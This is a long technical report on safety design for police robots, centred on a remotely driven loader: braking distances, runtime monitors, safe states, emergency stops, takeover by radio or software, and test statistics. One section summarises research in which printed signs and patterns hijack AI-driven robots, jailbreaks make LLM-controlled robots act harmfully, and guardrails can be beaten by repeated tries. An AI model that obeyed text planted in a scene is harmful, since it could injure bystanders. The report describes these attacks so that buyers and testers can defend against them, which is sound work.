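Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the braking rate. Someone walking briskly towards the loader at 1.6 metres per second covers another 2.7 metres in the 1.7 seconds before it stops. The crew must therefore keep people about 5.1 metres away, before adding any margin for sensor error.

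| Conditions | Loader travels | Person walks | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s on level ground | 1.0 m | 1.9 m | 2.9 m |
| **2 m/s on level ground** | **2.4 m** | **2.7 m** | **5.1 m** |
| 3 m/s on level ground | 4.4 m | 3.5 m | 7.9 m |
| 2 m/s down a 5-degree slope | 3.1 m | 3.9 m | 7.1 m |
| 2 m/s, stopped by the operator | 5.6 m | 5.3 m | 10.9 m |

Gravity cancels more than 40 per cent of the braking on the slope. In the last row, the operator takes two seconds to react to a picture that is already 0.3 seconds old, and the brakes then act at once. A sensor on the loader that applies the brakes automatically roughly halves the stopping distance.

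The sum is based on walking speed. A resident running from gunfire at 4 metres per second would cover 6.8 metres while the loader stopped from 2 metres per second, bringing the total to 9.2 metres. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports that engineers following existing safety standards for mobile robots calculate the space a robot needs to stop. An ISO report on robots in public places instead introduces a "shy distance", a minimum gap between the robot and bystanders who are not paying attention to it. A department could use both methods by calculating the distance for its worst permitted slope and speed, then giving officers one round number to remember.

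### Bounding a driver that nobody can inspect

The self-driving upgrade would probably use a learned controller, a neural network trained on examples to turn camera images into commands for the tracks. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot predict from them what it will do in a street it has never encountered.

A monitor can limit the danger without any model of how the network works. Twenty times a second, it takes the speed the network has requested and the distance to the nearest object, measured by a laser scanner. It calculates the distance needed to stop safely at that speed, adds half a metre for sensor error, and substitutes a lower speed if the gap is too small. With an object 4 metres away, the highest speed it allows is 1.3 metres per second. If something is within about 1.6 metres, the loader may not move towards it.

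The loader will stop before it reaches anyone if the scanner is accurate to within half a metre, the brakes perform as assumed and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. This holds however badly the engineers trained the network, so they can concentrate on proving claims about the scanner and brakes, which is far easier than predicting everything the network might do. The same monitor can limit a human operator.

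However, the loader has to touch objects to do its job. A monitor that treats every object as a person will halt the loader more than a metre short of the gunman's car. To finish blocking the car, the operator has to switch off the monitor in that direction, where a neighbour may be crouching. The loader should then move forward slowly, and only while she holds down a switch and a second officer watches the gap.

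A monitor that could tell people from cars would avoid this problem, but it would need its own learned detector and would no longer be simple. Agility Robotics is doing this with the next version of Digit, which will use an Nvidia computer to detect people nearby. A police department that used such a monitor on a loader would have to test the detector as thoroughly as the driving software, including on people who are hiding.

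Some rules depend on things that no sensor measures, such as whether a man in a car is about to drive at his neighbours. The monitor can require a named officer to confirm the threat by pressing a button, but it can check only that the button was pressed. An officer can also confirm that a car is empty when nobody has looked into the footwells.

Replacing a fact that sensors cannot measure directly with something they can measure could be worse than having no monitor. For instance, if the monitor treats a car as empty when the heat camera shows nobody inside, a green light would reassure an operator who might otherwise have asked someone to look. The display should instead read "officer reports car empty" and give the officer's name.

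### Why stopping may not be safe

On 15 June 2026 a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot drove towards a house in Chandler, Arizona, where police were investigating a possible weapons incident. Dot is 5 feet tall, weighs 350 pounds (about 160 kilograms) and can reach 20 miles per hour (Klebanov, 2025, *Meet Dot*). Officers told it to turn round, but it continued towards their perimeter (*Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation*). It was still there when the SWAT team set off a stun grenade (Prada, 2026, *A DoorDash Delivery Robot Wandered Into an Active SWAT Scene*). No operator was on the scene, so the police had to contact DoorDash, which sent a technician to remove it (Geo News, 2026). An employee took manual control to load it onto a truck (Libertatea, *Scenă ireală în SUA*).

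In a statement quoted by Moritz, a writer for the legal website FindLaw, DoorDash said its robot "behaved as designed" by stopping and waiting. That may well be true, but while a delivery robot that cannot continue does little harm by standing still on an ordinary street, at a siege it may block the officers' route or their view of the house. Accounts differ on whether it did so in Chandler. Prada writes that it did not directly interfere, while Mediafax's *Un robot de livrări a refuzat să părăsească zona* reports that police had to adapt their plan for entering the house.

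Driving away is generally no safer. Ten days earlier, a driverless Waymo taxi came to a blocked road near Phoenix airport, turned into a car park and circled there for several minutes, inside the perimeter of a search for an armed suspect. Hoodline's *Waymo Robotaxi Wanders Into Phoenix Police Manhunt Near Sky Harbor* (2026) describes officers shining torches into the empty car. In Chandler, the police had nobody on the spot who could move the robot. The department should make sure that someone on the spot can move its own loader.

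A safe state is the condition the robot must enter when something fails. The example loader has at least four possible safe states. It can freeze, with the brakes on, arm valves shut and engine off. It can hold, keeping the engine running so the arm can correct for leaking oil or a shifting load. It can also lower the load, or retreat.

| Response | A car is half lifted | A person is pinned against a wall | The loader blocks a doorway |
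|---|---|---|---|
| **Freeze** | The car stays up if the valves hold, but may slip if someone inside moves | The tracks keep pressing on the person | People inside cannot escape a fire |
| **Lower the load** | Ends the danger of a fall, but crushes anyone underneath | Helps only if the load is what pins the person | Little effect |
| **Retreat** | Drags the car off the claw | Usually frees the person, but may pull in a trapped foot | Opens the exit, but exposes officers sheltering behind the loader |
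| **Hold** | Gives officers time to look underneath, as long as the engine runs | Keeps up the pressure | Keeps the shield in place and the people inside |

If a loader stops with a car half lifted, it should hold the car in place by default. Valves that trap the hydraulic oil can keep the car up even if the engine fails. The loader should not lower the car automatically, because an officer has to check underneath first. She can then lower it with a control on a cable long enough for her to use it from behind cover.

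When the loader has pinned someone, it should stop pushing at once and ease back a few centimetres. Pinning is hard to recognise because high drive pressure without movement could mean that the loader is crushing a man against a wall or that it is successfully blocking the gunman's car. The operator therefore has to select the loader's task before it makes contact, and the display should show what the loader will do if the radio link drops.

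The loader should wait for a command at a doorway if anyone may be on the other side. Every crew also needs a way to release the brakes and tow the loader clear with another vehicle, because a disabled 4.5-tonne loader blocking the only exit could kill people in a fire.

These defaults can conflict. If the loader is holding up a car in front of the only door, retreating would clear the exit but drop the car. Engineers cannot program a good response to every such conflict, so the commander should avoid creating this one, even if that means lifting from a worse angle.

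### Robots that fall when the power goes

Unlike the loader, which stays upright with its engine off, a humanoid robot stands only because its motors constantly correct its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall. The average humanoid on the market is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms, according to Prather and Keller, whose study group worked under the engineering association IEEE. If its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 520 joules, and a child underneath would probably be badly hurt. A 45-kilogram robot dog running at 3 metres per second has less than half that energy.

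Engineers distinguish between a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, and a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to rest before cutting the power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop could make a walking humanoid more dangerous than the problem that prompted the stop. Agility saw this risk when an earlier version of its Digit robot lost communication with its external safety controller and fell. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains that Digit now makes a category 1 stop, which keeps its joints powered until it has come to rest safely. Agility still puts physical barriers between its deployed robots and workers.

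Stopping a four-legged robot can also be hazardous. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, written for one such robot, describes two stops. The button on the robot's back makes the joints stiff and unresponsive, and the robot may sink to the floor. The emergency button in the app cuts power to all the motors without locking the legs, so the robot can slide or roll on a slope or stairs. Police buy four-legged robots partly because they can climb stairs, so officers should never stand below one on stairs or a slope.

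The German company Neura says its 80-kilogram humanoid will first try to regain its balance and, if that fails, collapse onto itself, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. This claim comes from Neura's founder and is not evidence of how well the method works, and someone lying at the robot's feet would still be in danger. Other companies give their robots a heavy wheeled base, which is a better choice for a police force that does not need a robot with legs.

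Lifting makes balance even harder. Unitree's promotional video shows its H2-X humanoid raising a vehicle off someone. If the robot lost power, it would drop the vehicle and might also fall on the person. Even a controlled crouch would lower the vehicle onto them. Rescuers would have to put solid blocks under the vehicle before relying on such a robot, as a careful crew would with the loader.

No finished international standard covers these machines. ISO 25785-1, ISO's *Robotics* standard for robots that must balance actively, was still a committee draft under expert review in June 2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*. Mint reports that the panel expects to publish the standard by mid-2028.

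Even the finished standard would leave out most police uses. The draft covers industrial workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it omits robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by an operator. A remotely driven robot dog in an apartment block would be left out on both grounds. The revised edition of ISO 13482, ISO's *Robotics* standard for service robots, covers professional uses outside industry and was closer to completion in June 2026. Prather and Keller observe that the existing edition asks makers to minimise falling and overturning but does not address self-balancing robots. A department buying a legged robot before 2028 should therefore ask the maker to demonstrate what happens when someone cuts the power while the robot is halfway up a staircase.

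### Emergency stops, lost signals and locked weapons

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, requires that one human action be enough to trigger the stop. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function, without hindering the release of trapped people. It must stay in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine. The standard also forbids using the emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards.

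Designers must also ensure that operators can press the stop button without first weighing the consequences. This is difficult with the loader because cutting the engine in every situation could leave a person pinned. An operator who notices a car slipping has no time to work out whether freezing or holding is better, so the safety circuit has to choose the right stop for the current task.

A loss-of-link timer puts the robot into its safe state when the operator's signal stops for a set time. European law requires a machine with wireless controls to stop automatically when it no longer receives the correct signal, according to Lundteigen. The law exempts machines built specially for the police or the military, but a police buyer can still demand the same protection in the contract.

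A shorter timer stops the loader sooner when the radio link fails, but it also causes more needless stops. Suppose the controller sends 20 messages a second and the radio loses one in ten at random. A timer that trips after four missed messages in a row, or 0.2 seconds, would stop the loader six or seven times an hour. If it trips after ten, or half a second, random losses would practically never stop the loader, but at 2 metres per second it would travel a metre before starting to brake. Real losses come in clusters, for instance when the loader drives behind a concrete wall, so the crew has to measure them at the kind of sites where it works.

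The timer must also check that each message is new. Otherwise, a frozen controller that kept repeating "forward" would keep the loader driving. When the link returns, the loader should wait for the operator to look at the cameras and take control again. Deliberate jamming would also trip the timer, and the department needs separate defences against jamming.

Interlocks prevent a dangerous action unless certain conditions are met. The loader's gas valve could have a spring that keeps it shut, so that it opens only when it receives electric power. That power would pass through four switches in a row:

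- a supervisor's approval, which expires after a minute
- the operator's trigger
- a contact that closes only when the arm is empty
- a distance sensor that confirms the loader is clear of the car

A broken wire in the chain of switches blocks the gas. A switch stuck closed is more dangerous because it removes one condition for release without any visible sign, so the crew should test each switch before every callout. The chain also makes the gas less dependable. If each of the four switches has a 1 per cent chance of failing open, the gas will be unavailable about 4 per cent of the time. This is acceptable for the sake of preventing a wrongful release, provided that officers have a plan that works without gas.

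Buyers can specify how reliable these functions must be with ISO 13849, which grades the safety functions of machines from *a*, the lowest, to *e*. Each grade corresponds to a range for how often dangerous failures occur on average, according to the German accident insurer DGUV. For grade *d*, a chart from Certifico gives a range of one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours.

On the chart, the grade depends on the severity of the injury, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid harm. A fault in the loader's lifting limit could kill someone in the car, who would have little chance of escaping but would be exposed only rarely and briefly. That corresponds to grade *d*, which ISO 10218 also requires for the typical high-risk functions of industrial robots, according to Prather and Keller. If the loader regularly worked with people close by, the grade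 would be *e*.

A function that just meets grade *d* has at most about a 1 in 1,700 chance of failing dangerously during 300 two-hour callouts. That figure covers breakdowns but not faults in the rules the function follows. Prather and Keller add that such figures suit balance poorly, because whether a robot recovers from a stumble also depends on its posture and the floor. Hourly failure rates are a good measure of a valve's reliability but a poor measure of how reliably software will recognise a child behind tinted glass.

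### A stop button that the suspect can reach

A neighbour who sees the loader backing towards her father needs a large, obvious emergency stop button on the machine itself. The sensor maker Leuze says people must be able to recognise an emergency stop without thinking, which is why the button is red on a yellow background. A gunman would recognise it too, and if he pressed it while the loader was moving between him and the residents, he could leave them without a shield.

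Leaving the emergency stop button off the robot would prevent a gunman from pressing it to halt the operation, but would endanger anyone the operator cannot see. ISO has allowed guards against accidental pressing since 2015, according to the switch maker IDEC, but a gunman could also reach past any guard that a neighbour could.

The department can reduce the problem by making the stop button less useful to the driver. Pressing it should halt the tracks and the arm but leave the loader's weight where it is and any raised car in the air. If the loader is already blocking his car, stopping it won't help him because he needs it to move. Placing the buttons at the rear and on the rear corners would also force him to leave his car and walk past the machine in view of the officers. Those buttons would not help someone pinned at the front, so the loader also needs a pressure-sensitive bumper there,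 which the crew can disable only while the loader is blocking a vehicle.

Deciding whether the operator may cancel a stop remotely is harder. ISO's standard requires someone to reset the button at the machine. At a siege this could mean sending an officer into a gunman's line of fire, so a remote reset is reasonable, but the department should state in its safety records that this deviates from the standard. The first press should always stop the loader. The operator should be able to restart it only after she and the second officer have both checked the cameras and agreed that it endangers nobody, and the event log should record their names.

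The loader will spend most of its time in training, on trailers and in the workshop, where there will be many mechanics near it but no suspects. The stop button should follow the standard exactly in those settings. A supervisor should have to turn a key to allow remote resets at a siege, and the setting should expire when the crew switches the loader off. Otherwise, someone in another room could cancel a mechanic's stop the next morning while he is under the arm.

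## Protecting the robot from takeover and deception

The loader's limits and safe stops protect people from accidents, but may not protect them from someone who sends the loader false commands, changes its software or feeds its cameras misleading images. A steel stop halts the arm at 30 centimetres whoever is driving, but someone could change a limit stored in the main computer.

### How an attacker could reach the loader

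The most obvious way to take over the loader is through its radio link. If the loader acts on any correctly formed message, anyone with a suitable radio can drive it. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the messages, and authentication lets the loader check who sent them. The loader needs both, but authentication matters more, because a stranger who can drive it is more dangerous than one who can only watch its video.

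A false software update can do lasting damage, because it can rewrite the rules the loader applies and survive a restart. The maker's remote access is also a risk, because someone who stole a technician's password could reach every loader the maker supports. An attacker who gained Boston Dynamics' ability to shut down an armed Spot remotely could stop the robot during a siege.

The self-driving upgrade would give attackers another route if it relied on satellite navigation. Satellite signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them. In 2013, with the owner's permission, researchers from the University of Texas at Austin used false signals to steer a yacht off course while its instruments showed it on course.

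The loader can check its satellite position against the distance its tracks have covered. Suppose the track sensors are wrong by up to 2 per cent, or 1 metre in a 50-metre drive, and the satellite receiver by up to 2 metres. If the two positions differ by more than 3 metres, something is wrong and the loader should stop. A smaller shift could go unnoticed, and 3 metres is enough to put the loader on the pavement. Having the operator mark the destination on the camera picture would therefore be safer than having them mark it on a map. The runtime monitor's laser scanner doesn't depend on satellites, so it would still slow the loader near people.

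### Weaknesses in robots on sale

On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the Bluetooth set-up of four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoids G1 and H1. The weakness let an attacker within wireless range take complete control of a robot, which could then attack others nearby in the same way. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out.

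Nottinghamshire Police, in England, had begun testing a Go2. Makris said the force ignored him when he tried to warn it before going public. Any department with a robot needs a published address for such warnings and someone who reads them.

A flaw in one model may also exist in others. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) points out that Unitree's G1 humanoid shares its basic software design, Bluetooth set-up and cloud service with the company's four-legged robots, so findings about the G1 are relevant to police who own one of those robot dogs. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, reported that the G1 sent sensor and status data to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. A companion assessment, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), also found sophisticated protections, including two layers of encryption.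 A buyer therefore learns little about a robot's security from a truthful claim that it uses encryption.

In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. One exploited Unitree's cloud service, which gave out a robot's secret key without checking that the person asking owned the robot, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Because this flaw was in the cloud service, a department could have inspected its entire robot without finding it.

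Unitree responded much better this time. It fixed the cloud service in July, within about two months, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme says robot software released on 1 September blocks the attack, but he has not tested it. He showed the attack spreading between two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a large fleet.

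Robots built for armed forces can have equally basic flaws. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, has published two notices of weaknesses in the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics. *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025) described a version that neither encrypted nor authenticated its commands, so an attacker could impersonate the operator's tablet. INCIBE's July 2026 notice, which has the same title, described a newer control app that let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi steer the robot or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker disconnect the operator and keep her from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published either notice, and it listed no known attacks. Ghost Robotics has demonstrated a robot carrying a firearm, according to Isaacs and colleagues.

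The factory-robot maker Universal Robots set a better example when it released a corrected version of its software after a researcher reported a critical flaw through the US government's cybersecurity agency. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* adds that the correction does nothing until the owner installs it, so the department must assign someone to install it.

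In December 2026 a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a database of publicly disclosed flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the database contained evidence of a fix for 127 of 255 robot flaws, about half, compared with 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. An attacker could exploit 167 of the robot flaws over a network without logging in or needing the user to do anything. Researchers mostly examine the robots they can afford, so these figures do not measure how secure the average robot is. If the database contains nothing about a police loader, the most likely reason is that nobody has examined one for flaws.

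### Deceiving cameras and language models

An attacker can also mislead a robot by changing what it sees, without tampering with its software. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested a robot arm whose AI model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The arm put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials. When the researchers added a printed pattern designed to mislead the model, the arm succeeded in only 5 of 20. Their defence detected the pattern in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm completed the task in 16. Twenty trials are too few to show that the defence is dependable, since one that missed 14 per cent of attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching 20 in a row.

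Attackers can use text as well as visual patterns to mislead a robot. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (January 2026) describes how a model that reads signs may treat their text as instructions. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that the university's researchers succeeded in more than 87 per cent of attempts in their experiments with real robots, and describes another attack that leaves a robot frozen and unresponsive. At a Taiwanese conference, staff from the robot-security company VicOne held a printed flyer in front of a robot dog, which then threw a punch instead of making a heart sign, according to iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026). VicOne had trained the dog and sells protection against such attacks, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

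Earlier research focused on spoken or typed requests. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes two 2024 studies, BadRobot and RoboPAIR, in which researchers got language models to direct robots to do harmful things, for instance by making a harmful request sound ordinary.

Researchers have since built guardrails that check a robot's plan before it moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) tested one of these, RoboGuard, in simulation and in real buildings. RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92 per cent to below 2.5 per cent. But an attacker may be able to keep trying. If each attempt had a 2.5 per cent chance of success, 40 independent attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

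A command can also be safe but unauthorised. If a sign in the gunman's window made the loader reverse, the loader would free his car without breaking any speed or distance limit. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) tested a check that each action was authorised as well as safe. The check rejected every unauthorised action in a small live experiment, but the researchers have yet to run it at full scale.

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) evaluated three defences against printed text. The first tells the model to ignore any instructions in the scene. The second asks the same model, in a separate query, whether its plan follows the operator's command, but this query includes the same picture, so the same text may also mislead the check. The third blanks out all text, which at a siege would also hide house numbers and a warning label on a gas cylinder.

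The example loader has no language model, and the department should not connect one to the tracks, arm or gas. A model could safely describe the scene or translate what the gunman says, provided the operator also has the original picture and sound. The operator can be deceived too, because software can imitate her commander's voice from a short recording. Before acting on any order to use force, she should ask for a code word that the crew agreed on in person that day.

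### What the defences cost in an emergency

Every defence can also get in the crew's way, and an officer who finds it a nuisance may switch it off.

| Defence | Cost in an emergency | Arrangement for the loader |
|---|---|---|
| **Authenticated commands.** The loader obeys only controllers that hold its secret key. | A borrowed controller will not work if the crew's own one breaks | Pair a spare in advance and test both before each callout |
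| **Signed software.** The loader runs only software with the maker's digital signature. | The crew cannot install a quick repair of its own | Keep the last approved version ready, and never update during a callout |
| **Separate hardware for gas.** The supervisor's approval travels over its own radio to its own switch. | Another battery or radio can fail, leaving the crew without gas | Have a plan that works without gas |
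| **No cloud connection.** The loader has no route to the internet. | The maker cannot diagnose a fault remotely, and fixes arrive more slowly | Connect only in the workshop, with the arm disabled |
| **Operator identity checks.** The controller requires a card and a code. | If the operator is hurt, her replacement loses time logging in | Enrol the whole crew, and let anyone holding the controller stop the loader without logging in |

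Separate hardware is the most valuable of these defences because it still works after an attacker has taken over the main computer. The valve's only electrical path must run through the switch, or an attacker could bypass it. The same applies to the arm's lifting limit.

Encryption can also become outdated. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged agencies to upgrade their encryption after AI companies made discoveries that could weaken it. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, government agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But a police loader may stay in service for 15 years, so its maker must be able to replace the encryption without replacing the loader.

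### When an opponent cuts the link

A jammer transmits radio noise that drowns out the operator's signal, and authentication cannot prevent this. The loss-of-link timer then puts the loader into its safe state, so an opponent with a jammer can stop the loader whenever he likes. Removing the timer would be worse, because jamming could then leave a 4.5-tonne loader moving with no one able to stop it.

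The department can reduce the conflict by choosing safe states that help an opponent as little as possible. Staying put helps the gunman little, since the loader's weight blocks his car with or without a radio link. Automatic retreat is riskier, because the gunman could trigger it with a jammer. The commander should allow it only where the loader would otherwise trap someone, and only with the runtime monitor checking the route.

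Stopping is most harmful when the loader is shielding people as they walk. A stationary loader still gives cover, so the hostages should stay behind it until officers bring another vehicle. The commander should have that vehicle ready so that nobody's life depends on the loader continuing to move.

A second radio on a different frequency helps against accidental interference, but a powerful jammer may block both. An optical fibre is much harder to defeat because radio jammers cannot affect it, and both sides in Ukraine have flown drones on long fibres for this reason. The loader works within 300 metres of its operator, so it could unroll a fibre behind it and keep the radio as a backup. The tracks or a passing car might cut the fibre, but an opponent would have to both cut it and jam the radio to stop the loader.

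The crew also needs to know why the link failed. A concrete wall weakens the operator's signal, while a jammer usually raises the background noise. The loader should therefore record signal strength and background noise, and the controller should display the noise level at its own location. If the noise rises sharply as the loader approaches, the commander should suspect jamming and keep officers behind cover.

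Armies have a stronger reason than police to let a weapon continue after it loses its link to the operator, because their opponents jam constantly. A police loader may reasonably finish a short drive by itself, but it must never start or continue using force because the link is lost. Otherwise a gunman could remove the operator from the decision by jamming the link.

### Misuse by people with permission

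Authentication cannot stop insiders from misusing their access. An officer could log in properly and use the robot to lift a car out of anger, a mechanic could raise the pressure setting on the relief valve, and an administrator could use the cameras to spy on a former partner. In 2000, a man in Queensland, Australia, released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage after the local council turned him down for a job. He had worked for the contractor that installed the radio-controlled sewage system, and he used his knowledge and equipment to cause the release.

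The department should divide the work so that no one can both change a limit and approve the change. For example, a mechanic might set the relief valve while an inspector from another unit measures and seals it. The operator and the supervisor who approves force should have separate logins. The department must cancel a person's access on the day they leave or change jobs. It must also keep the event log where operators cannot alter it.

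Even when a second approval is required, two colleagues can collude, and a supervisor may approve everything a friend asks for. A second approval also takes time, so stopping or lowering the arm should require only the usual check beneath a raised car, not a supervisor's approval.

### A purchaser's checklist

According to HeadTopics' *ロボットの認識・動作に及ぶサイバーリスク*, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require from 20 January 2027 that malicious interference with a machine's controls does not create a danger. A police buyer should put the same duty in its contract, whether or not the law covers its robot. Piacente (2026), in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad*, reports researchers' advice to isolate such robots from critical networks, limit their permissions and require signed software.

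The department should demand from the maker:

- a different secret key for each loader, which the department can replace
- a list of every outside connection, what data it carries and how to switch it off
- a contact for reporting flaws, a deadline for fixing them and security updates for the loader's whole service life
- permission for an independent tester to examine the cloud service as well as the loader

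VicOne built a public security exercise around six areas: misleading instructions, tampered AI models, deceptive images, cloud services, communication between robot parts, and the checks on built-in software. A tester can use these as a starting point. On the example loader, the tester should also try to:

- drive it from a controller that the department has not approved
- install altered software
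- release gas or exceed the lifting limit while controlling the main computer
- log in as someone who has left the department
- cut each link during every task, including while the arm is holding a car

American law generally forbids jamming, so the tester should cut the radio links inside a shielded building or disconnect the antennas. In some tests, the crew should not know when the attack will come, because they also have to notice an attack when the robot is in use.

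| Sign of compromise | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|
| The loader moves without a command | A sticking joystick or valve |
| The map position disagrees with the camera picture | Tall buildings reflecting satellite signals |
| The link fails repeatedly near one building | A thick wall |
| A limit or software version has changed | Maintenance that nobody recorded |
| The loader sends data while idle | A scheduled diagnostic report |
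| The event log has a gap | A full or damaged memory card |

The crew usually cannot tell an attack from a fault during a siege, but the immediate response is the same for both. If the loader moves without a command, the operator should stop it and the commander should switch to the plan that works without it. If the loader is holding up a car, officers should put solid supports under the car before anyone cuts the power. Afterwards, the department should disconnect the loader from every network and have a specialist copy its memory before a mechanic resets it, because a reset could erase evidence.

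## Testing whether the robot keeps to its rules

The example loader now has rules on force, physical limits, safe stops and defences against takeover. All of them rest on assumptions, such as that the brakes slow the loader by 2 metres per second every second, or that the operator reacts within two seconds. Testers replace these assumptions with measurements and check whether the crew and the machine together do what the rules require.

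### Five stages of testing

Testers should begin with the stage where a failure would do the least harm. If the loader fails at a later stage, its engineers fix the fault and the testers repeat every earlier stage that the fix could affect.

| Stage | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Components** | Cut the oil pressure under a raised load 200 times, and show the person detector thousands of pictures | Whether each part meets its specification | Whether the parts work together |
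| **Simulation** | Run 100,000 virtual approaches to a parked car | Which combinations of conditions cause trouble | Anything the programmers left out of the virtual street |
| **Closed track** | Brake on wet tarmac, on gravel and on the steepest permitted slope | Real stopping distances and video delays | How people react to the loader |
| **Staged encounters** | Actors play the gunman and the commander, and dummies stand wherever the loader could reach | Whether the crew keeps to the rules under pressure | How a terrified or drunk person would behave |
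| **Supervised trial** | Take the loader to real callouts without its claw or gas | Everyday problems with streets, radios and tired crews | Rare accidents, or anything about force |

Good test results for a component are weak evidence that the whole machine will perform well. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. A detector that finds 99 per cent of the people in test pictures may do much worse when mud covers the lens or the loader's arm blocks the view.

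The test track should include transitions between surfaces as well as a range of surfaces. CJTTEC reports that robot dogs can have trouble moving from dry pavement to sand or shallow water, and a tracked loader may slide when it moves from gravel to wet paint. Testers should also measure braking after an hour of hard use, when the brakes are hot.

In staged encounters, actors should never stand within the robot's reach, because nobody yet knows whether its protections work. Testers can put dummies there instead, but should first confirm that the robot detects them as people. An unheated dummy barely shows up on a heat camera, and a detector trained on walking people may ignore a figure that slides along a rail.

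The supervised trial is a good time to test the self-driving upgrade. While the operator drives, the software can run on the loader without controlling the tracks, and engineers can later compare its choices with hers. But this comparison does not show how people would have responded if the software had been driving.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose the loader has a probability *p* of a wrong action each time the crew uses it, for example touching an occupied car before anyone has checked the back seat. If the uses are independent, the chance of *n* clean ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

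(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the crew needs about 3,000 clean uses, and more if anything goes wrong:

| Wrong actions seen | Uses needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Years at 30 uses a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 | 100 |
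| 1 | About 4,700 | 158 |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 210 |

No police department can wait a century, and the loader would wear out long before then. A machine that is far too dangerous could therefore still have a good record after a few years of service.

The 95 per cent is the chance that a series of 3,000 uses will expose a robot that fails, on average, once in 1,000 uses. About one time in 20, such a robot would get through the series without a failure by luck. A maker can exploit this by starting a new series after each failure. If its repairs change nothing and it makes ten attempts, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one series will have no failures. The department should demand the results of every series, including those the maker abandoned.

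The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs on a test track often aren't. Suppose the testers run 30 different scenes 100 times each. If the outcome depends only on the scene, so that the loader either always handles low sun or never does, the 3,000 runs count as only 30 trials. If none fails, they show that the failure rate is below about 10 per cent, when the testers might claim it is below 0.1 per cent.

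### What simulation and hard cases add

A robot could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders, opponents and teammates, according to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Even ten conditions with four settings each, such as four kinds of light and four kinds of road surface, produce about a million combinations.

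With a few dozen well-chosen runs, testers can include every *pair* of settings at least once. They would then catch a loader that fails whenever low sun coincides with a wet road, but might miss a failure that also requires a child in dark clothes.

Engineers can test far more combinations of conditions in a simulator than on a track. They can also search for the point where the robot stops behaving safely, for instance by making a virtual pedestrian walk slightly faster in each run until the loader no longer stops soon enough. They can then repeat the worst cases on the track. Searching for failures is the best use of simulation, because a simulated failure is worth investigating even if the virtual street is crude.

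Clean simulated runs are harder to interpret because they depend on assumptions about how well the loader's tracks grip the road, how noisy its sensors are, and how people move. Testers can check these assumptions by staging the same scenes in the simulator and on the test track and comparing the results. But the rule of three also applies to this check. If 60 such pairs agree, the loader could still pass in the simulator but fail in reality in up to 5 per cent of scenes. To bring that figure below 1 in 1,000 by counting alone, testers would again need 3,000 real runs.

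Simulation therefore saves work only if engineers have other reasons to trust it. They can trust a model of braking more readily than a model of how a cornered man will react, because braking follows well-understood physics and a few dozen measurements can confirm the model on each surface. A simulator that predicts stopping distances well might be useless for predicting whether a neighbour will run. The Department of Defense says it requires its staff to accredit each simulation for a specific intended use, and a police department could adopt the same rule.

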